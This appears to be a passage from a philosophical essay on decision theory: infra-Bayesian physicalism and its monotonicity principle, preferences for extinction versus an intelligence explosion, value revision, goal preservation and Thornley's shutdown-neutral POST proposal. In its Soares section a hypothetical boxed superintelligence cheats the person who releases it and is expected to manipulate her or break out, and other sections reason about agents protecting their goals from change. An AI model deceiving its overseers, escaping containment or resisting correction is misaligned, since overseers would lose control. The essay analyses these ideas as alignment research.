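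A hypothesis in their theory therefore describes the world from the outside. It consists of a set of possible physical states and a joint belief about which state the world is in and what various programs return. The agent can be uncertain about programs because it can't run them all. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a program P returns 0 or 1. It believes a certain lamp is on with probability 0.9 if P returns 1, and 0.3 if P returns 0.

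An infra-Bayesian agent handles uncertainty that it can't put a number on by using a set of probability distributions instead of one. It picks the policy with the best worst case across the set. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), a critical post on LessWrong, compares this to assuming that a malevolent deity called Murphy controls the world. In the lamp example, the agent's set includes a distribution for every probability from 0 to 1 that P returns 1.

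### The bridge transform

Such a hypothesis doesn't list the programs that the world runs, so Kosoy and Appel work out which ones run with an operation called the bridge transform. Roughly, they imagine a program returning a different result while the physical state stays the same. If that would contradict the hypothesis, the physical world depends on the result, and the program counts as running. Otherwise the program may not be running.

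Whatever P returns, the lamp has at least a 0.3 probability of being on and at least a 0.1 probability of being off, so 0.4 of the probability needn't depend on P. The remaining 0.6 depends on P because it covers the cases where the lamp is on if P returns 1 and off if P returns 0. So the world runs P with a probability of at least 0.6. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that, for a program with two possible results, the probability that it isn't running is at most the overlap between the two distributions of physical states.

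The transform sets no upper limit, so P may run with any probability from 0.6 to 1. Kosoy and Appel explain that a closer look at the world might always reveal another small feature that depends on P. They wanted a more detailed description of the world only ever to narrow the agent's uncertainty, but an agent that had ruled P out from a rough description might have to reverse that conclusion. The agent can therefore become confident that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't.

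### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy and Appel measure outcomes by losses, which are like utilities except that lower is better. Suppose P is an experience of agony, and one agent assigns a loss of 10 if P runs and 0 if it doesn't. A second agent wants P to run and assigns the reverse. Each agent can leave the lamp connected to P or disconnect it. If the agent disconnects it, nothing the agent knows about depends on P.

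| | Lamp connected | Lamp disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that P runs | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Worst expected loss for the agent that minds P | 10 | 10 |
| Worst expected loss for the agent that wants P | 4 | 10 |

The agent that wants P to run keeps the lamp connected, but the agent that does not want P to run has no reason to disconnect it, because in the worst case P runs anyway. This second agent acts exactly like one whose loss is 10 whatever happens.

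Kosoy and Appel prove that, whatever loss function we give an agent, it acts as if each world had the highest loss among that world and all those that run the same computations and more. They conclude that we might as well allow only loss functions that already have this form, and call the requirement the monotonicity principle.

The principle compares sets of possible results, not numbers of programs. Let y be the actual results of all the programs, and let α be the set of results that the physical world leaves open, which always includes y. The more the world computes, the smaller α becomes. For any two such sets, the principle requires that

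if α′ contains α, then L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′)

Kosoy gave a reader the example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. The programs R and G compute what it does after seeing red and green, respectively. To write out the sets, suppose that each program can return 0 or 1, and that R in fact returns 0 and G returns 1. We can write this pair of outputs as 01.

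| Programs that run | Results left open | Permitted losses | Forbidden losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 10 | 2 |
| R only | 00, 01 | 3 | 0 |
| G only | 01, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 01 | 3 | 5 |

Running neither program must be the worst case and running both the best, though ties are possible. The principle doesn't compare R alone with G alone, because neither set of open results contains the other. An agent with the permitted losses much prefers red to green, but adding green never makes the outcome worse for it. An agent with the forbidden losses would rather experience nothing than see the green room, and would rather see red alone than both rooms.

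(Kosoy's example simplifies a little. The world might reveal only that the two results differ, which leaves 01 and 10 open, so that neither program has fully run. The principle covers such sets too.)

Kosoy and Appel also construct a loss function for selfish agents that satisfies the principle. The agent's loss is that of its best-off copy, with anything that copy doesn't live to experience counted as the worst possible. If two copies live full lives with losses of 2 and 9, the agent's loss is 2, and making a third copy can't raise it. Kosoy and Appel call this construction somewhat arbitrary, but any selfish agent that obeys the principle must regard death as the worst outcome and can never be worse off for having another copy.

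Under this theory, the worst outcome for an agent that cares about more than itself is the destruction of everything that matters to it. Creating a separate world that never interacts with ours can't make things worse, even if everyone there is in agony. The agent can wish that somebody had been happy instead of in pain, since these are different computations, but it can't wish that the pain had simply not occurred.

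A reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death and asked how the theory could describe them. Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know." About a year after publication, she called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something strange.

### Kosoy's three responses

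Kosoy set out three possible solutions in the discussion under Dai's list of open problems, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). She didn't mind that her agents have to care about their copies, but considered monotonicity a much more serious problem.

Kosoy's first suggestion was to find a different bridge transform. She wouldn't be surprised if one existed, because nobody had derived the original from axioms. It was just the only natural construction so far that did everything she wanted. She and Appel had considered a simple alternative in 2021, in which a program runs only if the hypothesis requires it to. They rejected it because a more detailed description could then contradict a rougher one, which they expected to harm the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy also pointed out that if a new transform allowed every loss function, anthropic reasoning might become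 a matter of preference again, as Dai had found with UDT.

Another possibility is that humans are not physicalist agents. Kosoy and Appel thought this the most plausible answer in 2021, since our ancestors had no need to think of minds as physical computations, and people took centuries to stop treating human minds as special. We might instead be agents that start from our own observations. But Kosoy suspects that such agents always end up believing they live in a simulation. They might then trade with whoever runs it, and so behave like physicalist agents anyway.

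The third option is to accept the consequence. We would have to say either that experiences worse than death don't matter, or that they don't exist and people who seem to have them are temporarily unconscious. We would also have to say that if there are several copies of someone, only the best-off copy matters. Kosoy wrote that she didn't like this solution at all, but felt compelled to keep "a (very skeptical) eye on it".

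The 2021 write-up also suggests that nobody can be certain death is the end. Suppose the end of all experience has a loss of 10 and a miserable explosion has a loss of 8. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that apparent extinction would be followed by an afterlife with a loss of 2, so it gives apparent extinction an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and chooses it over the explosion. This agent obeys the principle but behaves as if it preferred doom, so an unusual prior can again produce the same behavior as a forbidden value. This isn't a convincing account of most people who would choose death over endless agony, since few of them are counting on an afterlife.

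Dai doubted that Kosoy's approach would succeed. He hadn't studied the mathematics in detail, and relied on informal accounts and on his experience that philosophical solutions that seem nearly complete tend to run into new problems. Some people who had looked into the details also seemed less optimistic than Kosoy. Kosoy agreed that the problems were still open, but thought her results so far supported the intuition behind UDT. Dai thought that depended partly on whether she could do something about monotonicity.

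### Removing the principle

The 2023 post that introduced Murphy argues that the difficulty goes beyond physicalism, because the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism in general, given some reasonable extra assumptions. The lamp example shows why someone might suspect this. The agent that doesn't want P to run gives up on preventing it because it considers only the worst case, in which P runs no matter what the agent does.

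Kosoy and Appel later added a note to their write-up saying there did seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle. Marcus Ogren presents one in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). He calls the original transform "liberal", because it always allows that every computation might be running, and replaces it with a "conservative" one. The new transform starts with the cases in which as little as possible runs, then adds others to keep the beliefs coherent. An agent still can't be confident that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the world has computed it.

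Under the conservative transform, P runs with probability 0.6 if the lamp is connected and doesn't run if it is disconnected. The agent that minds P now has an expected loss of 6 if the lamp is connected and 0 if it is disconnected, so it disconnects the lamp. Ogren's agents can also avoid running a harmful computation themselves. An agent that wants to know how a person would react to something dreadful can estimate the answer with rough rules instead of simulating the person in detail.

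This agent has the drawback that Kosoy and Appel foresaw. If its description of the world leaves out the lamp, the agent concludes that P isn't running, and it has to withdraw that conclusion once the description includes the lamp. But people often have to do the same. Someone who sees no sign that an animal is in pain may reasonably believe it is comfortable, then change her mind after examining it more closely.

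### Doom and the explosion as sets of computations

Kosoy and Appel don't discuss intelligence explosions, so this example extends their original principle. Suppose an explosion would run every computation that doom would run, plus others, and every program would return the same result in both futures. The explosion's loss could then be no higher than doom's, so an agent could be indifferent between the two but couldn't prefer doom.

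The agent that values doom at 0 and the explosion at −1 has losses of 0 and 1. If we built it on the original theory and these were the only two futures, it would act as if doom also had a loss of 1, because it could never rule out the extra computations. It would then have no reason to choose policy B, whose only advantage over policy A was to move 0.3 of probability from the explosion to doom. An agent that preferred the explosion to doom could keep its preference. This restriction favours one side of the dispute, unlike the requirements of transitivity or bounded utility.

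Real futures are very unlikely to be nested in this way. Let H be the lives of everyone up to the point where the two futures diverge, W the lives of wild animals on an Earth without people, and M the thoughts of the machines that an explosion would create. Doom runs H and W, while an explosion that covers the Earth with computers runs H and M. Neither set contains the other, so the agent may prefer either future. Any animals that survived the explosion wouldn't live exactly the lives they would have lived after doom. A single computation that runs only under doom is enough to prevent nesting.

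The principle does apply to a third future, which runs H, W and M, and it requires that future to be at least as good as doom. The loss doesn't depend on where a computation runs, so the machines could produce this future by simulating the doomed Earth exactly. An agent that preferred doom to the ordinary explosion could not prefer doom to this future, although everything it dreaded about the explosion would still happen. This requirement is hard to accept, even for someone who doesn't share the dread.

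Nesting also fails when the agent decides between doom and the explosion, because its program then returns a different result in each future. The principle applies only when comparing worlds in which programs return the same results, so the agent can assign a high loss to its own program returning "explosion", whatever runs afterwards. Such an agent would choose doom because it objects to its own decision rather than to the explosion. Kosoy acknowledged that losses can depend on results as well as on what runs, though she didn't think this changed the general picture.

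Both versions of the theory also limit how an agent can care about the speed of an explosion. The loss function's only inputs are the results of programs and the set of results that the physical world leaves open, so time is not an input. If a fast explosion and a slow one ran exactly the same computations, the agent would have to value them equally. Speed can matter only by changing which computations run, as it would if people with less time to adapt had more frightened thoughts. As with Broome's rules, an agent can comply by preferring doom to every explosion.

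Kosoy and Appel asked how much harm an AI would do if it followed a version of its user's values that satisfied the principle. They saw that it could choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but thought something must already have gone terribly wrong if these were the only options. The choice between policies A and B shows that the problem can arise earlier, while gradual progress is still possible.

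### Evidence against the values or against the theory

If infra-Bayesian physicalism described ideally rational agents, its original form would give us a reason to think that preferring doom in the nested case is irrational. Kosoy called the theory her best guess about the type of mind that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become. The theory was designed to stop agents from privileging their own observations, but it also helps with several other problems, such as how an agent can care about things it doesn't observe. Ogren takes this as evidence that the theory reflects a deeper truth.

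But this success isn't evidence for the monotonicity principle, which depends on the assumption that an agent can never rule a computation out. Ogren drops that assumption and keeps the rest of the framework. A theory can therefore be right that agents should care about computations even if it is wrong that more of them is never worse.

One could also try to explain away the values that conflict with the principle. A commenter on the 2021 write-up tentatively suggested that evolution gave people an intense aversion to suffering because it usually helped them survive, and that a preference for not existing is an accidental side effect. Even if this is true, evolution also explains why people want to stay alive, so an evolutionary origin alone gives no reason to trust one desire and dismiss the other.

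The principle is a weak objection to minding agony because it comes from the agent's inability to rule out hidden computations, combined with its attention to the worst case. A nurse can't rule out that someone somewhere is having exactly the experience her patient is having, but she still has reason to relieve the patient. If she puts the chance of this at 20% and assigns the experience a loss of 10, relieving her patient reduces the expected loss from 10 to 2. Kosoy notes that ordinary probabilities don't work with the bridge transform, because it would then count more or less every program as always running. This limitation of one method for identifying computations has no bearing on whether agony is bad.

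For now, the conflict is a stronger reason to doubt the original formalism than to doubt the values it excludes. Kosoy takes a similar view when she calls the conflict an objection to her theory. Deriving the original transform from axioms could change this, but only if people who mind suffering found the axioms harder to give up than the wish that the suffering had never occurred.

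## Whether an agent may choose or revise its own values

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses its policy from an earlier standpoint but doesn't take its values from that standpoint. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has questioned why an agent should take its policy from one point in its history and its values from another.

### Going back to earlier preferences

Ngo starts from UDT2, the version in which the agent limits how long it spends choosing a policy. As he describes it, the agent returns to an earlier state of knowledge, spends a short time looking for the policy that would best serve its utility function given what it knew then, and applies that policy to its present situation. The earlier agent knows less and has less time to think, yet it uses the later agent's utility function. Ngo found this suspicious, and asked how an agent that goes back so far that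 it doesn't know who or where it is could know what it cares about.

His first repair was to let the policy depend on values as well as observations. The earlier agent would choose a plan that specifies what to do for every utility function it might end up with. To compare such plans, it has to add up the satisfaction of different utility functions, which has no standard method. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to end up with either of two functions. Both assign 0 to doom, but one assigns −1 to an explosion and the other assigns 0.5. The agent must decide now whether to install a device that would replace a coming explosion with doom. Installing it is worth 0 on both functions, and leaving it out is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0.5 = −0.25, so the agent installs it. But we can multiply every number in the second function by four without changing the preferences it represents. Leaving the device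 out is then worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 0.5, so the agent doesn't install it.

Ngo next had the earlier agent choose a value-learning rule along with the policy. The rule would turn whatever the agent later learned into a utility function, on a scale that allowed comparisons. He soon withdrew this version. One problem with it is that if the rule also sets the standard by which it is judged, the best choice is a rule that makes the agent want whatever it is going to get.

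Ngo's final version also goes back to an earlier set of preferences, U′, which includes preferences about how the agent's values should develop. The agent picks the policy and the value-learning rule that together best satisfy U′. Ngo admitted that it seems odd for an earlier self to tell the present one to change its utility function, but he doubted that this was any odder than telling it to change its policy. He said the proposal brings UDT "closer to an ethical theory, not just a decision theory", but that he hadn't thought about it very much.

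A theory of this kind could rule out a preference for doom. If U′ ranks doom last and the agent now prefers doom to an explosion, the agent may have drifted from the values it would have chosen from its earlier standpoint. But if U′ ranks the explosion last, the same theory could require the agent to prefer doom even after it has outgrown that preference.

So the verdict depends on which earlier preferences count. Suppose a woman feared intelligent machines at fifteen, welcomed them at thirty and fears them again at fifty. Going back to fifteen and going back to thirty give opposite answers. Choosing the last time she was calm and well informed would already mean judging which changes of mind were improvements, and her younger selves might disagree about that too. Going back to birth is no help, because a newborn has no views about how its values should develop. If we justify U′ by appealing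 to still earlier preferences, we have to justify those too. Dai's selfish agent faced the same choice of where to stop when it tried to rewind its values. Ngo's appeal to preferences about change is least needed where it works best, which is when a person's earlier and later selves would all approve of the same path.

One participant in the discussion thought ordinary updateless decision theory could already handle an agent that is uncertain about its own values. The agent can treat its true utility as unknown, choose a method at the start for learning about it, and treat the results as further observations. He added that this describes an agent with rigid values, not one that builds its values gradually as its concepts change. He also worried that such an agent would sacrifice what it cares about for the sake of worlds where it cares about something easy to provide.

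Ngo gave an example of such a sacrifice and accepted it. In one possible world lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in the other it is the reverse. An agent that wants paperclips finds itself in the lollipop world and meets an agent that wants lollipops. The lollipop agent says that, before it knew which world it was in, it committed to a deal in which each agent hands over its resources in the world where the other's goal is easy. If one agent's resources can make ten of the easy item or one of the hard one, then without the deal the paperclip agent makes one paperclip in this world and ten in the other, an average of 5.5. With the deal, it gets none here and twenty there, an average of 10. UDT tells it to hand over its resources. Ngo didn't think this committed anyone to every such bargain, and said it would be "nuts" to hand everything to an agent that wants pain merely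 because pain is easy to produce. But he gave no rule for telling the two cases apart.

Another participant said that UDT2 was meant for agents whose preferences never change, so a "current" utility function that differed from the original would be a bug. That answers Ngo's puzzle for such agents, but people's preferences do change. Ngo compared a commitment to a part of the mind that still gets a vote but no longer learns. For example, someone who becomes furious whenever he is mistreated is harder to mistreat, but he may keep reacting that way long after he could have found a better response.

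### Why agents usually protect their goals

An earlier self that judged only by U′ would usually choose to pass U′ on unchanged. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised the argument and looked for situations where it fails. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function.

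The pill that raises an agent's utility for the explosion from −1 to 0.5 shows why both conditions matter. The agent declines the pill when it judges futures by its current utilities. If it instead judged each future by the utilities it would have at the time, it would value taking the pill at 0.7 and accept. It would want a pill that made it value every future at 1 even more. An agent that didn't anticipate how the pills would affect its later choices would take either one if paid a penny.

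*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) points out that this analysis assumes a perfect maximiser, and studies agents that make poor decisions or have inaccurate beliefs. Such an agent might take the pill by mistake. It would then have a new goal and, by the same argument, a reason to protect that goal.

Even a perfect maximiser can have a reason to change its goals when other agents respond to them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, which makes it easier to deal with. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical machine that wants only paperclips and meets a being that can read its source code. The being orders the machine to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, and will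 make a thousand times as many paperclips as the machine could, but only if it obeys. Adopting the new goal then serves the machine's present goal best, because the being would detect any pretence.

These exceptions depend on what the other agents want, as did the earlier case in which people offered to help an agent that stopped preferring doom. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) notes two similar exceptions to the claim that agents do better by becoming more rational. Others may treat an agent worse because it is rational, or the agent's final goal may include being irrational, as with Schwarz's agent who wants not to maximise.

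In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to its goals, because from then on it doesn't have that goal. Their argument concerns what rationality requires, so an agent might still protect its goals in practice.

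The argument works against a rule that applies only to the ends an agent has at each moment, but less well against expected utility maximisation. When the agent decides whether to take the pill, it still has its old utilities, and taking it ranks below declining on those utilities, by 0.1 to 0.4. Taking the pill is therefore a mistake when the agent chooses, whatever it wants afterwards. Timing is even less of a problem for an updateless agent, because it uses one utility function to judge a policy that covers all its later choices.

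### Changing values or only acting differently

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to show that self-interested people have reason to become what he calls constrained maximisers. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who share this disposition, even when she could gain by cheating them, whereas a straightforward maximiser cheats whenever she would gain by it.

With the earlier payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 2 each. A straightforward maximiser whom others recognise gets 1, because nobody cooperates with him. If people can misread each other, the comparison depends on how often they do. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser correctly reads the person she meets, and let c be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. She can expect q + c, and a straightforward maximiser can expect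 1 + 2c(1 − q). Her disposition is better if

q > (1 + c) / (1 + 2c)

She needs to be right more than two thirds of the time if everyone else is a constrained maximiser, and more than three quarters of the time if only half of them are.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds two answers in the book to the question of what happens to her values when she acquires the disposition. On one, the disposition is a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion, that makes her cooperate whatever she wants at the time. But then her cooperation seems neither voluntary nor rational, because Gauthier says that rational choice serves present preferences. On the other, she has acquired a new preference for cooperating with people who share it. If cooperating with such a person is now worth an extra 1.5 to her, she gets 3.5 by cooperating and 3 by cheating. Her choice is voluntary and rational,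 but she is no longer constraining herself, because she most wants to cooperate.

MacIntosh thinks the second answer is right. He rejects the idea that people could simply resolve to cooperate and keep to it, since someone who still wants the larger payoff has no reason to keep the resolution. (By 2013, Gauthier had given up the idea of constrained maximisation.)

But MacIntosh assumes that each player's choice is logically as well as causally independent of the other's, and UDT doesn't. Two updateless agents that run the same code know that they will choose alike, so both cooperate without new preferences or a mechanism that overrides their existing ones.

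In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992), the same philosopher applies his view to nuclear deterrence. A country wants as little harm as possible. Its enemy will attack unless the country would retaliate, but after an attack, retaliation would only add to the harm. MacIntosh argues that the country's leader should come to prefer retaliation for its own sake. She acquires this preference because having it prevents harm, but she doesn't prefer retaliation as a means of preventing harm, so she has no reason to give up the preference when deterrence fails.

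This reasoning can give an agent a reason to acquire the disputed preference for doom. Suppose an agent values gradual progress at 1, an explosion at 0.5 and doom at 0. A rival is considering whether to start an explosion, but dreads extinction and can tell how the agent would respond. With the following probabilities, the agent would do better if it were going to choose doom:

| What the agent does beforehand | Chance that the rival starts an explosion | Response | Expected utility at the start |
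|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | Lets it happen | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Acquires a final preference for doom | 0.1 | Chooses doom | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Adopts a policy of choosing doom | 0.1 | Chooses doom | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

The agent in the second row has changed its values, while the one in the third row only acts as if it had. If the rival goes ahead, both choose doom, but the third agent still thinks the explosion would have been better. An observer who saw only that choice couldn't tell them apart.

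The two agents would behave differently if an explosion began by accident, with no rival to deter. The agent that simply prefers doom would choose it, while the updateless agent would let the explosion happen, because its policy called for doom only as a response to a rival. MacIntosh anticipates something like this and recommends a narrower preference, for retaliating only against attackers whom the readiness to retaliate would have deterred. As the new preference becomes more specific, the two agents behave alike in more situations. But even when both choose doom, the updateless agent is sacrificing something it still wants, while the agent with changed values has no regrets.

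### Cooperation without kindness

Updateless agents can cooperate without changing their values, which has led some people to expect too much of them. Nate Soares, who helped develop FDT, wrote that many people mistakenly think agents following FDT or UDT will be friendly to one another and perhaps to humans. Someone had suggested that a superintelligent machine that wanted only paperclips might leave humanity a few stars. Soares replied that such a machine cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips.

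One of his examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock will cooperate whatever happens, so the machine defects and gets 3 instead of 2. The machine would also defect against a trusting person if the person's choice didn't depend on the machine's.

The machine's behaviour towards the rock can change if other agents care how it treats the rock. Suppose 10% of its opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock. Cooperating with everyone is worth 2, while exploiting the rocks is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the machine cooperates with rocks too. If more than half of its opponents were rocks, it would exploit them, even though its attitude to rocks would be the same.

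Soares then considers someone who has the machine locked in a box and offers to release it in return for half the universe. For the bargain to work, her decision to release it must depend on whether it would keep its word. Suppose she looks at its code, doesn't fully understand it, and guesses that there is a 50% chance it will. She expects a quarter of the universe, decides that this beats her alternatives, and lets it out. But she would have made the same guess about a machine that was going to cheat her, so the machine does better to cheat and get the whole universe instead of half.

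She could avoid this if she understood the machine well enough to tell whether it was honest. Soares suspects that anyone who understood machines that well could build one that wanted good things for people, and wouldn't need the bargain. He also expects a superintelligent machine to manipulate her or break out long before the bargaining starts, but his point about bargaining doesn't depend on that prediction.

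The same reasoning applies to an updateless agent with a final preference for doom. It might spare humanity as part of a deal if its partners could tell whether it would keep its word and the deal made an explosion less likely. But it wouldn't spare anyone whose choices didn't depend on its own, and the deal would give it no reason to stop preferring doom.

### Advising an agent and designing one

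An agent that already has goals will usually protect them, but someone who builds an agent has to give it goals. In a 2026 essay on LessWrong, Abram Demski distinguishes decision theory as advice from decision theory as a guide to design. An adviser considers a person's beliefs, values and available actions, which together make up what Demski calls a decision-point, and tells her which action is best. A designer compares decision procedures, which give an action for every decision-point, and asks which would do best if we built it.

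Demski thinks the designer's approach defines decision problems better. For the designer, a problem takes in a decision procedure and produces a world. That world can depend on what the procedure outputs at several decision-points, as when Omega works out what an agent would do on seeing a full box. We can then check whether a given procedure could face the problem as described.

Demski requires decision problems to be calibrated, meaning that whenever a problem uses a procedure, the beliefs it supplies must match how often things are true, given what the agent observes, when that procedure makes the choices. The smoking lesion problem fails this requirement for causal agents. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and the problem includes the belief that 90% of smokers have it. Causal agents always smoke, so in a population of them only 50% of smokers have the lesion, and the 90% figure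 is false. Demski imposes the requirement because an adviser looking at a single decision-point would miss this, since believing the figure is not inconsistent.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes passes the check, and agents that leave the small box behind do better on average. Some philosophers say this shows only that leaving the small box is the best policy, and that taking both boxes is still the best act. Demski rejects this compromise. He argues that if we judge procedures by their average results on calibrated problems, UDT is optimal, and the older theories can't be defended as answers to a different question.

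A stricter version of calibration would also require the agent to have accurate beliefs about whether it is real or only part of Omega's calculation. This version favours agents that update, but it has to build in a rule such as SIA or SSA, which Demski dislikes. The philosopher David Lewis rejected this kind of requirement because he wanted decision theory to advise people who don't fully know their own minds. Demski answers that a designer has no reason to build such flaws into an agent. He grants, though, that real agents are often badly mistaken and that a fuller theory would have to explain how they learn.

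A drawback of his defence of UDT is that the designer must choose the agent's prior. An adviser can tell a causal or evidential agent what to do from its present beliefs and values, plus some causal information for the causal agent. An updateless agent also needs a prior, which has to come with the procedure because a decision problem doesn't provide one. Since a prior can partly serve as a utility function, the designer who chooses it also settles part of how the agent weighs one world against another.

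Demski's definition still treats utilities as part of the problem, and requires the agent's estimates of them to be accurate. But a designer who controls everything about an agent also chooses its utility function, and has goals of their own. If an agent values the explosion at −1, an adviser tells it to pick policy B. A designer who values the explosion at 0.5 thinks policy A is better, and so would rather build an agent that prefers the explosion to doom.

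This gives the designer a reason to exclude the preference for doom, but it doesn't show that an agent with that preference is irrational. A designer who preferred doom would make the opposite choice. Even the designer who values the explosion at 0.5 might build an agent that prefers doom if the agent had to deter the rival in the earlier example. Asking which values the designer ought to have raises the original question again.

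Demski also describes a third approach, which starts from observing agents in the world. The parts of an animal mostly work together, as a shark's skin helps it glide through water, and he suggests that an agent's decisions should likewise not work against one another. The agent could make all its decisions under the same uncertainty about what is worth caring about, rather than to serve one fixed utility function, and decide differently at different times because its evidence about what is worth caring about differs. If the agent has no such uncertainty, this is ordinary UDT. If it is uncertain about enough, including which possible world matters, it behaves like an agent that updates, and can refuse to pay Omega because it wants its gains in the real world. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this out. The approach would let Ngo's changing agent revise its values without treating its earlier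 self as an opponent, provided that both are trying to answer the same question.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a preference that designers could give AI systems so that they never resist being shut down, even if their other goals turn out badly. His main condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, such an agent will pursue its goals effectively without giving anything up to hasten or delay shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid-based games to collect coins while choosing at random among the available trajectory lengths,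 and that the agents scored close to the maximum on both.

Some philosophers would call a POST agent irrational. It has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, and still has none if we improve the long one, so no ordinary utility function can represent its preferences. A series of trades might also leave it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it, and that whether philosophers consider this rational matters little as long as we can train agents to do it.

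POST would rule out some preferences for doom. Suppose extinction would leave nobody to maintain a machine that follows POST, so it would stop after ten years, while an explosion would keep it running for a thousand. The machine can't prefer either future to the other. But Thornley defines lacking a preference between two options as choosing between them at random, so if the machine had to choose, it would sometimes choose extinction.
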